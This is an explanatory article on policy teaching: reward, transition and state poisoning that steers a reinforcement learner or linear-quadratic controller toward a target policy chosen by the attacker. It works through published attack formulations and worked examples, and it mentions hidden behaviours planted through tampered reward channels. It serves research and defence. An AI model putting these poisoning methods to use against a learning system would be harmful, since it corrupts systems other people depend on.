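# Policy teaching attacks: changing rewards or dynamics so that a reinforcement learner adopts a chosen policy

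## What does it mean to teach a learner a policy by changing its environment?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent or learner takes actions in an environment. After each action, the environment changes and returns a number, the reward. Over many rounds, the learner settles on the behaviour, or policy, that gets the most reward. That policy depends on the rewards and on how the environment responds to actions, so anyone who can alter either can influence what the program learns to do. In a policy teaching attack, the attacker chooses a policy, then looks for a change to the training environment, preferably a small one, that leads the learner to adopt it. A well-meaning party who redesigns incentives faces almost the same problem, and most of the theory applies to both cases.

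### The environment and the learner

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ afterwards. "Markov" means that the reward and the probability depend only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state. A learner may act forever, so to keep its total reward finite, a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

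*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an environment with two states, A and B, and two actions. Staying in the current state gives a reward of 1, moving to the other state gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the policy "always stay", the value of either state is therefore 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A Q-value grades a single action. Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s once and following policy π from then on. Suppose the learner in A moves once and afterwards stays put. The move pays 0, and the stream worth 10 begins one step late, so the Q-value of moving is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The Q-value of staying is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The same sum, written for any MDP, is the Bellman optimality equation:

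$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big],\qquad V^*(s') = \max_{b} Q^*(s',b)$$

𝔼 is the average over the states s′ that the action may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and V*(s′) is the value of s′ to a learner that acts as well as possible from then on.

An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q* in every state. Here that means staying, by 10 to 9.

The target policy in this example is to move at every step, in both states. Under the original rewards it earns nothing, so a learner that follows it gives up the full 10. The two Q-values make the policy look closer to optimal than it is, because the 9 is the value of moving once and then staying at every later step.

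### The attacker's problem

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, put the problem in a form general enough to cover changes to rewards, to transitions or to both. Write $\overline M$ for the original environment, $\widehat M$ for the altered one and $\pi_\dagger$ for the target policy:

$$\min_{\widehat M}\ \mathrm{Cost}(\widehat M,\overline M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi_\dagger,\widehat M)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi,\widehat M)+\epsilon\quad\text{for every other policy }\pi$$

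The attacker looks for the smallest change to the environment that makes the target policy outscore every other policy by at least a margin ε. A policy's score, ρ, is its average reward per step, with earlier steps weighted more heavily when γ is below 1. In the two-state example, "always stay" scores 1 and "always move" scores 0. The constraint compares scores only in the altered environment, so the attacker can choose a policy that performs terribly in the original one, though a worse target generally requires a larger change.

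Rakhsha and colleagues measure how much an attack changes the environment with a single number, which the attacker tries to minimize. For each pair of a state and an action, they add the change in reward to the change in transition probabilities, with a weight on each, and then combine the results across pairs. If the weight on transitions is infinite, the attacker can change only rewards (reward poisoning), and the problem reduces to a convex program, a type of problem that standard software can solve to the true minimum. If the weight on rewards is infinite, the attacker can change only transitions.

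Without the margin, the target policy might only tie with another, and the learner could settle on either. Ma and colleagues point out that requiring the target policy to be strictly better, but by no particular amount, is not enough, because the set of successful alterations then does not include its boundary. The attacker can always reduce the alteration slightly, so a smallest successful one may not exist.

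Researchers measure the margin on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly. Ma and colleagues require the target action's Q-value to exceed that of every other action by ε in every state, while Rakhsha and colleagues compare policies' overall scores. In the unaltered example, staying has a Q-value 1 higher than moving. If the learner is equally likely to start in A or B, "always stay" scores 1, and a policy that moves out of A but stays in B scores 0.95, because it loses only the first step's reward, and only when it starts in A. The same preference for staying is therefore a margin of 1 in Q-values but 0.05 in scores. The score margin is smaller because the score weights a bad action by the share of time the policy spends in the state where it takes that action.

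### Four choices that define the threat

How dangerous such an attack is depends on what the attacker can change. The most common target is the rewards. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, the attacker changes the rewards in a stored data set but not the recorded states or actions. Rakhsha and colleagues argue that transitions are sometimes a more natural target. In inventory management, market supply and demand drive the state from one step to the next. For a conversational agent, the state is the history of the conversation, which the other speaker contributes to. The related-work survey in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also covers attacks on groups of learners and action poisoning, where the attacker replaces the learner's action with another before it takes effect.

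Researchers often assume that the attacker knows a great deal. The attacker in Ma and colleagues' paper has the original data set and knows the learning algorithm, including which estimate of the transitions the learner will pick when several fit the data equally well. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker knows the environment fully but knows nothing of the learner's algorithm or internal parameters, except that the learner is assumed to be a competent reward maximiser. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, assume the most knowledge. Their attacker knows the environment and the algorithm and reads the learner's table of Q-values at every step, so only future randomness is hidden. All of these are white-box attackers. A black-box attacker has to estimate the environment by watching, so the guarantees are weaker. Aguilar Escamilla,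 Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards*, study both kinds, with proofs for the white-box attack and mainly experiments for the black-box one.

The attack also depends on whether the learner plans from a fixed model or dataset, or learns as it acts. A planner computes the best policy for an environment model, which it is either given or estimates from a batch of records. The attacker alters the model or records beforehand and succeeds if the planner finds the target policy optimal. Zhang and colleagues consider this the easier case, because the attacker has all the data at once. An online learner adjusts after each piece of feedback, so the attacker must interfere with each reward or next state as it occurs. Such a learner may never settle on one policy, so whether the target is optimal is a poor measure of success. Rakhsha and colleagues instead measure the fraction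 of steps on which the learner's action differs from the target's, which the attacker tries to drive towards zero.

The last choice is the norm, the rule that turns many small alterations into one figure. A claim that an attack requires little alteration means little unless the norm is stated. Suppose an attacker shifts all four rewards in the two-state example by 1. The sum of the shifts (the ℓ1 norm) is 4, the square root of the sum of squares (ℓ2) is 2, and the largest single shift (ℓ∞) is 1. Rakhsha and colleagues regard the largest shift as the better measure for a planner, whose environment the attacker changes once, and the running sum as the better one for an online learner, where each interference adds to the total. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also use a running sum, and call an environment attackable only if that sum grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. Zhang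 and colleagues cap the alteration at each step and minimise the number of steps before the learner adopts the target policy, so "attack cost" in their paper is an amount of time, not reward.

### Changing a policy versus deceiving one

Policy teaching happens while the learner is still learning. A large separate literature studies attacks on a policy that has finished training. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with the video game Pong. The attacker changes a few pixels on the screen, so the program mistakes the state s for another state s′ and takes the action that its policy prescribes for s′, perhaps moving down where it should have moved up. The attack doesn't change the policy, so the program plays as it did before once the altered pixels are removed. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on learners that use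 deep neural networks, also distinguishes data poisoning during training from deceptive inputs during inference, when the finished system is in use.

In the two-state example, a learner trained on the clean rewards chooses to stay in both A and B. An attacker who can only misreport the state cannot make it move, because it stays whichever state is reported. An attacker who can change the rewards during training can teach the learner to move in both states, and it will then do so without further interference. The line between training and deployment is less clear for a system that never stops learning, since, as Zhang and colleagues observe, its policy remains open to attack for as long as it runs. Because such a system keeps learning, clean rewards might also undo the damage in time.

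### Why reward shaping cannot do the job

Engineers often alter rewards for benign reasons. A learner that gets its only reward at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find it, so they add bonuses along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. For example, a bonus for every step towards a goal, with no matching penalty for stepping back, rewards a learner for going round in circles.

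Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that is free of this fault. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each reward the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, these additions telescope. Each step's +γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ(s′), which discounting scales by γ, leaving only −Φ(s) for the state s where the run began. The learner's actions can't change this remainder, so every Q-value in state s drops by the same Φ(s). The differences between the actions' Q-values stay the same, and therefore so does the optimal policy.

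We can test this on the two-state example by giving A a potential of 0 and B a potential of 10. Moving from A to B now gives an immediate reward of 9, against 1 for staying in A, but staying in B gives 0 and moving back to A gives −10. The Q-values in A are still 10 for staying and 9 for moving. In B they are 0 and −1, so staying is still better in both states. Ma and colleagues used a potential of 10 in both states. Every reward fell by 1, the learned policy was still to stay, and the learner's calculation converged in a single iteration.

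Shaping is meant to speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner, which updates a table of Q-value estimates after each step, makes the same updates with potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if its initial estimates were higher by Φ(s). Because shaping of this kind has the same effect as changing the initial estimates, an attacker can't use it to change the policy the learner eventually adopts, whatever potential they choose.

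Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other addition to the rewards can change the optimal policy in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. It need not do so in every environment. In the two-state example, adding a reward of 0.5 for each move is not potential-based, but the Q-values become 10 for staying and 9.5 for moving, so the learner still stays. An attacker therefore needs an addition that is not potential-based and is also large enough to change which action has the highest Q-value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing every reward transformation that preserves the optimal policies.

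If an alteration makes the learner adopt the target policy, adding any potential-based shaping term gives another alteration that does the same, with the same margin in Q-values. There are therefore infinitely many sufficient alterations whenever there is one, and the attacker chooses among them by how much each changes the environment.

### Who could do this, and has anyone?

In the most common scenario, users supply the reward through their feedback. Zhang and colleagues note that recommender systems take clicks, purchases or viewing time as reward, and that conversational systems can take the user's sentiment or the length of the chat. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot greets a user with a compliment. A friendly user thanks it, which the system decodes as positive reward, while a hostile user feigns anger and so teaches it to stop giving compliments. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues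 add a scenario in which a developer trains a learner in someone else's untrusted simulator, and a tampered reward channel plants a hidden behaviour that the developer never asked for.

There is much less evidence of real attacks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and that was soon posting racist and misogynistic remarks. Tay was meant to learn more about language the more people chatted with it, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". He did not explain how the attack worked, PCWorld reported, though many people suspected that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it had learned the phrases as well as repeating them.

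If that suspicion is right, Tay fits the theory badly. Its users fed it text, and neither news report describes them altering a reward signal. There is also no sign that anyone had a target policy in the technical sense, or calculated the smallest change that would install it. Although the episode is decent evidence that strangers will corrupt a system that learns from them, it does little to show that reward poisoning has happened. The other researchers motivate their attacks with scenarios and support them with proofs and simulations. None of their examples is a documented case of someone altering a deployed learner's rewards or transitions to install a policy chosen beforehand. Part of the reason may be that such an attack would be hard to notice, since a learner that has adopted the target policy is doing what it learned from its rewards.

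## How does an attacker compute the smallest change to stored rewards?

Ma and colleagues study a learner that trains on a batch of T stored records, each containing a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. Before the learner receives the batch, the attacker may change any reward by any amount but does not change the states or actions.

The learner first estimates an MDP from the records. Its estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of records with state s and action a that end in s′, and its estimate R̂(s, a) is the average reward in those records, so every state-action pair must appear at least once. The learner then computes the optimal policy for the estimated MDP as though the estimates were exact, which is called certainty equivalence.

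The attacker wants the smallest change in rewards after which this calculation returns the target policy and no other. This is a two-level problem, because the attacker's optimisation contains the learner's. Such problems are often hard, since a naive search would rerun the learner's planning for every candidate set of rewards, but here the attacker can remove the inner problem.

### From two levels to one

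Most of the learner's calculation is easy for the attacker to model. P̂ depends only on the recorded states and actions, so it stays constant when the attacker changes the rewards. R̂ averages the recorded rewards, so it is linear in them.

The obstacle is the maximum in the Bellman equation, as the two-state example shows. Under the clean rewards, staying has a Q-value of 10 and moving has 9. If moving instead gave a reward of 1 and staying gave 0, the Q-values would swap. Averaging the two cases makes all four rewards 0.5 and all four Q-values 9.5, but a learner that gets 0.5 at every step collects only 5 in total. An average of two valid solutions is not always a solution, so the set of solutions is not convex, and a solver that improves its answer step by step could stop at one that doesn't make the smallest change.

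The attacker has an advantage over the learner, though, and already knows which action should come out on top in each state. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with the Q-value of the target action, and add their Q-value margin ε as a separate constraint:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{r,\hat R,Q}\quad & \lVert r-r^0\rVert_\alpha\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \hat R(s,a)=\text{average of } r_t \text{ over the records of } (s,a)\\
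& Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',\pi_\dagger(s'))\big]\\
& Q\big(s,\pi_\dagger(s)\big)\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\epsilon\quad\text{for every other action } a
\end{aligned}
$$

Here r⁰ is the list of clean rewards, r is the altered list, and α sets the norm (α = 2 gives the Euclidean norm). The average 𝔼 over next states uses the learner's estimate P̂. The last line of the program justifies the substitution in the line above it, because the altered equation and the Bellman equation agree when the target action has the highest Q-value in every state.

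Every constraint is now linear in the unknowns, and the α-norm is convex for every α ≥ 1, so the problem is a convex program. The margin makes it somewhat stricter than the original problem, which only required the target policy to be the unique optimum, so the solution can change the rewards by more than uniqueness alone would need.

### The two-state example by hand

The target policy moves in both states. Write m for a reward for moving, s for a reward for staying, and V for the value of a state under the target policy. With a margin of 1, the last constraint becomes

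$$
\begin{aligned}
m_A+0.9\,V(B)\ &\ge\ s_A+0.9\,V(A)+1\\
m_B+0.9\,V(A)\ &\ge\ s_B+0.9\,V(B)+1
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two lines cancels the future values and leaves m_A + m_B ≥ s_A + s_B + 2. Under the clean rewards, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4. The attacker has to close this gap of 4 by raising the rewards for moving, lowering the rewards for staying, or both.

The Euclidean norm of the change is smallest when the attacker changes all four rewards by the same amount. Each staying reward drops from 1 to 0, and each moving reward rises from 0 to 1, so the norm is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Moving now has a Q-value of 10 and staying has 9, so both original constraints hold with equality. Ma and colleagues got the same rewards from their solver.

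With a general margin ε, the gap is 2 + 2ε and the smallest change has Euclidean norm 1 + ε. For a margin of 0.1, the norm is 1.1. The attacker can bring the norm as close to 1 as they like but can't reach it, because at 1 the two actions tie.

The change has a larger Euclidean norm than the clean rewards, whose norm is only √2 (about 1.41), so the attack isn't subtle.

### Why a sufficient change always exists

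The program has a solution for every target policy. The proof uses a one-to-one map between reward tables and Q-value tables, with the transitions held fixed.

To get from rewards to Q-values, start with any table of guesses and apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation over and over. Each round shrinks the largest difference between any two tables of guesses by a factor of γ or better, so all guesses converge to the same table. Going from Q-values to rewards only takes a rearrangement:

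$$R(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

The attacker can therefore choose any Q-table and compute the rewards that produce it. One table that works for any target policy assigns ε to the target action in each state and 0 to every other action. The highest Q-value in each state is then ε, so the formula gives a reward of (1 − γ)ε for the target action and −γε for the others.

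In the two-state example, these rewards are 0.1 for moving and −0.9 for staying. They make the learner adopt the target policy, but the change to the stored rewards has a Euclidean norm of about 2.69, compared with 2 for the smallest change that works. The construction ignores the clean rewards, so it proves that an attack exists but gives little information about how large a change is needed.

The proof also assumes that the attacker can set rewards to any value. If all rewards had to stay between 0 and 1, the largest margin the attack could achieve in the two-state example would be 1.

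### What the attack costs

Ma and colleagues bound the cost with a number, Δ, that anyone can compute from the clean data. In each state, take the clean Q-value of the best rival action, subtract that of the target action and add ε. Δ is the largest result over all states, or 0 if none is positive. If n is the number of records for the rarest state-action pair, the cost of the best attack satisfies

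$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,n^{1/\alpha}\ \le\ \lVert r^*-r^0\rVert_\alpha\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,T^{1/\alpha}$$

Both bounds follow from the one-to-one map between rewards and Q-values. Under this map, the largest change in any reward is at least 1 − γ and at most 1 + γ times the largest change in any Q-value.

The upper bound comes from raising the Q-value of every target action by Δ/2 and lowering every other Q-value by Δ/2. This gives the target its margin in every state and changes no reward by more than ½(1 + γ)Δ. The lower bound comes from the state where the target action is furthest behind. There, either the target action's Q-value must rise by at least Δ/2 or the competing action's must fall by at least Δ/2, so some reward must change by at least ½(1 − γ)Δ.

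In the two-state example, Δ is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, and there are four records, one for each state-action pair. The lower bound is 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 and the upper bound is 0.5 × 1.9 × 2 × √4 = 3.8. The true minimum, 2, lies between them. The Q-table used to derive the upper bound is the best one here, since it gives 10 to moving and 9 to staying. The bound is too high because it allows for each reward to change by 1.9, when a change of 1 is enough.

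The bounds differ by a factor of 38, which grows as γ approaches 1, so they give a poor estimate of how large the change must be. They are more useful for comparing target policies, because both are proportional to Δ, which the attacker can compute before solving the optimization problem.

The bounds also show how the smallest change depends on the size of the batch. The learner averages the rewards for each state-action pair, and at least one of the smallest changes always shifts every record of a pair by the same amount. If the batch in the two-state example held each record 100 times, the Euclidean norm of the change would rise from 2 to 20, but each reward would still change by 1. The norm of the clean rewards would also be ten times larger, so more data of the same kind does not make the learner safer relative to the size of its rewards.

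### Two grid worlds

The two-state attack requires a large change to the rewards because it has to reverse the learner's preference in both states. Ma and colleagues also tried the program on two mazes, where the target policy differs from the clean policy only along a route. Each batch held one record per state-action pair, and the margin was 0.1.

In the first maze, the learner gets a reward of -1 for an ordinary cell, -10 for a penalty cell and 2 for reaching the goal. It then stays at the goal and gets 0 forever. The best route is longer than the target policy's, which takes a shortcut through penalty cells. The attack succeeded and changed the rewards by 2.64 in Euclidean norm, about 12% of the clean rewards' norm of 21.61.

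Most of the changes in Ma and colleagues' diagram of the maze are as expected, with increases along the shortcut and decreases along the long route. The decreases are largest near the start, at 0.572, and shrink to 0.515, 0.464 and so on, each about 0.9 times the one before. They shrink because a change further along the route has less effect at the start, where the learner has to choose between the routes.

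The largest change adds 2.139 to the reward for pressing "up" at the goal, which both routes reach. A target policy has to name an action in every state, and the experimenters chose "up" for the goal. Once that action is rewarded, a learner at the goal can repeat it forever, so arriving sooner is worth more and the shortcut becomes attractive despite its penalties. This change accounts for about two thirds of the squared cost. If the task ended at the goal, the attacker would have no such reward to alter.

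The second maze has a near goal with a reward of 1 and a far goal with a reward of 2, and each step gives a reward of −1. The learner prefers the near goal. The attacker sent it to the far one by making a change to the stored rewards with a norm of 0.38, about 3% of the original rewards' norm of 11.09. The change was probably this small because the far goal was only slightly worse to begin with.

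### Changing only a few rewards

Minimizing the Euclidean norm spreads an attack over many rewards. Changing one reward by 2 gives the same norm as changing four rewards by 1 each, so many small edits usually give a smaller norm than one large edit. The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes, so a unit of change increases it by the same amount whichever reward is changed. Minimizing the 1-norm therefore concentrates the changes on the rewards where they have the most effect.

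In the first maze, the attack changed only one reward. Adding 3.27 to the reward for choosing "up" at the goal was enough to send the learner through the penalty cells, while the clean rewards in that batch had a 1-norm of 105. In the second maze, the attack changed 12 of 124 rewards, and the changes had a 1-norm of 1.05, compared with 121 for the clean rewards.

Minimising the 1-norm tends to produce few edits, but it doesn't guarantee the fewest. In the two-state example the minimum is 4, the size of the gap, and several attacks reach it. One is a non-target-only attack that lowers both staying rewards by 2 and leaves the moving rewards unchanged. The attacker could also succeed with one edit, by raising the reward for moving out of A by about 4.22, but this isn't a solution to the program because its 1-norm is above the minimum.

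Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse attacks can be easier to carry out and harder to detect. Easier execution is plausible, since an intruder may only have time to alter a few records, but harder detection looks doubtful in their own example. The altered reward at the goal is 3.27, in a maze where no genuine reward exceeds 2 and every genuine reward for staying at the goal is 0. Checking the range of the rewards would reveal this attack, and also the Euclidean one, whose altered reward there is 2.139. A small norm means the total change is small, which is only loosely related to whether anyone would notice it.

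### Controllers that admit only some targets

The one-to-one map needs a finite table of states and actions. Vehicles and robots have continuous positions, speeds and forces, and engineers often control them with a linear-quadratic regulator. The state s and action a are now lists of numbers. The next state is As + Ba plus random noise, where A and B are matrices. Instead of a reward, the controller receives a loss to keep low:

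$$L(s,a)=s^{\top}Ds+d^{\top}s+a^{\top}Ea+c$$

The matrix D penalises being in the wrong state and E penalises effort. The vector d shifts the preferred state, and c is a constant. The best controller for such a loss is always linear, a = Ks + k. The gain K sets how strongly the controller reacts to the state, and k is a constant push. The gain is

$$K=-\gamma\,(E+\gamma B^{\top}XB)^{-1}B^{\top}XA$$

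where X describes how the future loss grows with the state. It comes from the Riccati equation, which plays the part of the Bellman equation here.

An attacker who falsifies the losses can't choose an action for each state separately, because the learner adopts only linear rules. Many linear rules are also impossible to induce. In the simplest system, the state is one number and the action is added to it, so s′ = s + a and the formula becomes K = −γX/(E + γX). E must be positive and X can't be negative, so K always lies between −1 and 0. A controller with K = −0.5 halves the state's distance from the origin at each step, and some admissible loss makes it optimal. No admissible loss does so for K = 0.5, which pushes the state away from the origin, or for K = −1.5, which makes the state overshoot the origin at every step, though it still converges there.

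Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a target to be reachable. They build on the control theorist Rudolf Kalman's question of when a given controller is optimal for some loss. Their conditions restrict only the gain K. If K is reachable, an attacker can obtain any constant push k by choosing d. In the one-number system the state comes to rest at −k/K, so the attacker can make it settle anywhere, despite having limited control over how the system reacts.

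Ma and colleagues avoid unreachable targets by having the attacker define its own loss, compute the best controller for that loss, and use that controller as the target.

The way the learner estimates the loss adds another difficulty. The learner finds the quadratic function that best fits the recorded losses, but considers only functions with admissible weights (D positive semidefinite, E positive definite). Because of this restriction, the attacker can't replace the learner's optimisation problem with a few linear equations. Ma and colleagues instead solve a stricter surrogate problem, which requires the best unrestricted fit to have admissible weights.

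A toy version of their example shows how the surrogate can reject an attack that works. Suppose a learner has to choose the non-negative number closest to −3. It chooses 0, so an attacker who wants 0 has succeeded. The surrogate rejects this attack because the unrestricted best fit, −3, is negative. Every attack that the surrogate accepts works, but it may miss one that requires a smaller change. The surrogate problem is convex, however. The target K is a known constant, so multiplying out the formula for the gain leaves the unknowns E and X only in linear terms.

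### Steering a vehicle to the wrong place

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane, with a loss that drives it to the origin. They recorded 400 steps under random forces, then altered the losses so that the learner would instead stop the vehicle near the point (0, 1). The learned controller matched the target to every digit they printed. The change had a Euclidean norm of 0.73, about 0.65% of the clean data's norm of 112.94. When they minimized the 1-norm instead, the attack changed 10 of the 400 records, and the change had a norm of 5.44, compared with 2,088.57 for the clean data.

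These percentages are much smaller than those for the mazes, but the target was also easy. Its gain K is almost identical to the clean controller's, and the main difference is in k, where one component goes from roughly 0 to 1.35. The attack changes the vehicle's destination but not how it steers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rewards would have to change to teach a different gain.

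Huang and Zhu ran a similar test with a vehicle in three dimensions, and their target policy also keeps the gain and changes the constant push. To make the attack harder to detect, they require all the falsified losses to come from a single quadratic function of the recorded states and actions, which keeps the records consistent with one another. Ma and colleagues let the attacker alter each loss separately. In their simulation the clean losses fit a quadratic exactly, so a learner that checked its fit could find errors that clean data would not produce.

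With the consistency condition, Huang and Zhu needed to change the data by 2.296% of its norm. Ma and colleagues' figure of 0.65% was for a different vehicle and destination, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure the effect of the consistency condition. Huang and Zhu's problem is convex without a surrogate, because the attacker chooses the quadratic function directly and the learner recovers it. They also prove that a small falsification of the loss changes the controller by at most a proportional amount, which is some reassurance about accidental errors.

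### Falsifying the states instead

An attacker might have access to sensor readings but not to the losses. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, King, Do and Chen (2023) alter only the recorded states, so the learner learns a false model of the system's dynamics. They assume the learner already has the true loss function. Otherwise, the unaltered losses would no longer match the falsified states, and the learner might detect the mismatch.

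The attacker first looks for a false matrix Ã that would make the target controller optimal and is as close as possible to the matrix estimated from the clean data. The attacker then simulates the false system with the recorded actions and replaces the real states with the simulated ones. Because the first step minimises the change to the matrix rather than to the states, a smaller change to the states might also work.

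This problem isn't convex because the Riccati equation multiplies two unknowns, Ã and the matrix describing future loss. When an attacker changes losses instead, the matrix A is fixed, and the equation is linear in the remaining unknowns once the target K is given. King and colleagues find an approximate solution by alternating between Ã and the future-loss matrix, holding one fixed while they solve for the other.

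Unlike the two vehicle attacks, this attack changes the gain K. On a randomly generated system, the attacker tried to raise one entry of K from 4.69 to 9.36, and the learner arrived at 9.22. For this to work, the learner's estimate of the system had to be badly wrong, with one entry of the estimated matrix rising from 0.11 to 2.57.

The results were less exact on a model of a car's suspension. The attacker's target was the best controller for a much softer spring. One of the four gains went from −0.31 to −1.70, close to its target of −1.74. Another went from 30.52 to only 30.8, when its target was 32.1. King and colleagues describe the errors as small, but the second gain moved less than a fifth of the intended distance. The practical effect was modest, as the suspension took slightly longer to settle and the ride was less comfortable.

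An attacker who falsifies the dynamics can teach a controller that fails to stabilise the system. Huang and Zhu point out that their attacker, who falsifies losses, can't do this because such a controller is never optimal for a loss with strictly positive weights. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), the attacker poisons the data used to identify the system so that the planner designs a controller that makes the real system unstable. This attacker knows neither the true system nor the planner's design method, but also doesn't choose a particular target policy.

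A defender can use the same idea. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who watches a system to learn the most damaging way to disturb it. While the intruder gathers data, the defender adds a feedback signal that changes how the system actually behaves, so that the intruder learns a disturbance close to a milder one of the defender's choosing. The defender minimises the distance between the learned disturbance and this target, plus a penalty on the size of the signal. The two disturbances may therefore differ slightly when an exact match would require too large a signal.

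## How does the problem change when the one changing rewards means well?

Someone who wants to change an agent's policy can also do it openly, by offering incentives. Parents whose child goes to the park after school can offer extra television time, or money for a snack, if the child comes home. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, call this policy teaching and model it as a Markov decision process. The party offering the incentive, called the principal, adds it to the agent's own reward, and the agent plans to maximize the total.

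### What a payment costs

The principal has a limited budget and can't punish the agent with negative payments. The budget caps the total discounted payment that the principal expects to make once the agent has adopted the new policy, so an offer that the agent never takes up uses none of it. Ma and colleagues instead measure the size of an attack with a norm that counts every altered reward, whether or not the learner takes the corresponding action again.

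In the two-state example, suppose the principal wants the agent to move at every step, with the Q-value of moving at least 0.1 above that of staying. Paying 1.1 for each move is enough, and the discounted total is 1.1/(1 − 0.9) = 11. No smaller total works. Moving earns the agent nothing by itself, so its value V under the target policy equals the discounted total of the payments. The agent could stay for one step, earning 1, and then resume moving, so V must be at least 1 + 0.9V + 0.1, which means at least 11. With a budget of 10, the principal can't teach this policy.

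An attacker who changes rewards only for non-target actions could get the same margin by lowering both staying rewards by 1.1, and would then not have to intervene while the learner complied. The principal, however, has to keep paying the agent for exactly as long as it complies.

Zhang and Parkes attach payments to states, which restricts the principal further. The agent receives a payment for being in state A whatever it does there, so the payment can only influence where it wants to go next. To make the agent leave both state A and state B for the other, the principal would have to make each more valuable than the other, which is impossible on any budget. Zhang and Parkes point out in a companion paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), that rewards on states alone also can't make an agent strictly prefer always staying. Rewards on state-action pairs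 remove the obstacle. Ma and colleagues' proof that a sufficient change always exists therefore needs separate rewards for each action.

### One policy, or the best policy the budget can buy

If the principal has a particular policy in mind and knows the agent's rewards, the cheapest incentives Δ solve a linear program:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\Delta}\quad & V_{\Delta}(\text{start})\\
\text{subject to}\quad & (P_{\pi_\dagger}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi_\dagger})^{-1}(R+\Delta)\ \ge\ \epsilon\quad\text{for every other action } a\\
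& \Delta\ge 0,\qquad V_{\Delta}(\text{start})\le D_{\max}
\end{aligned}
$$

V_Δ(start) is the expected discounted payment from the starting state under the target policy, and D_max is the budget. The matrix P contains the transition probabilities between states, under either the target policy or the alternative action a. Multiplying the rewards R + Δ by (I − γP)⁻¹ gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the target policy. The long inequality therefore requires the next state to be worth at least ε more, on average, after the target action than after any other action. Fixing the target policy in advance makes the constraints linear, as in the attacker's convex program.

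Parents may not have one policy in mind, though. They want the child home, preferably without a stop at the park, and would accept the best behaviour they can get with limited incentives. In this version, a form of principal-agent reward shaping, the principal has a separate reward function and looks for the policy that scores highest on it among those the budget can induce. Zhang and Parkes proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the environment, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

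Their proof uses the knapsack problem. The agent passes a row of items and can take or leave each one. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and raises the principal's reward by its value, so the principal has to add the weight back to the agent's reward for each item it wants the agent to take. Suppose the principal can add at most 10 in total, and three items have weights 6, 5 and 5 and values 9, 7 and 7. Choosing the most valuable item first gives the principal 9 and leaves too little for another. Choosing the other two gives 14. With many items, the principal may have to compare a huge number of combinations.

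So the hard part is choosing the target policy, since teaching a chosen policy takes only a linear program. Zhang and Parkes choose it with a mixed integer program, which adds a variable for each state-action pair that equals 1 if the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. On a desktop computer of the time, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. A modern machine would be much faster, but the time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states, so it could probably handle only somewhat larger problems.

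### Finding out what the agent wants

The principal usually doesn't know the agent's rewards. Watching the agent narrows the possibilities, because its policy must be optimal for its rewards, which gives linear inequalities that those rewards satisfy. Inferring rewards from behaviour like this is called inverse reinforcement learning. A wide range of rewards can still fit the same behaviour. If all the agent's rewards were ten times larger, it would behave the same way but need incentives ten times as large to change. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a car dealer who learns what a buyer likes but not how much money is at stake, and offers a five-dollar discount.

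They decided against asking the agent directly. Few people could put a number on each state of the world, and a principal who can't dictate the agent's actions probably can't make it sit through an interview either. Their alternative, active indirect elicitation, uses the incentives themselves as questions:

1. The principal guesses a set of rewards that fits everything observed so far.
2. The principal computes incentives that would produce the target policy if the guess were right, and offers them.
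3. The agent settles on its best policy under those incentives, and the principal observes it.
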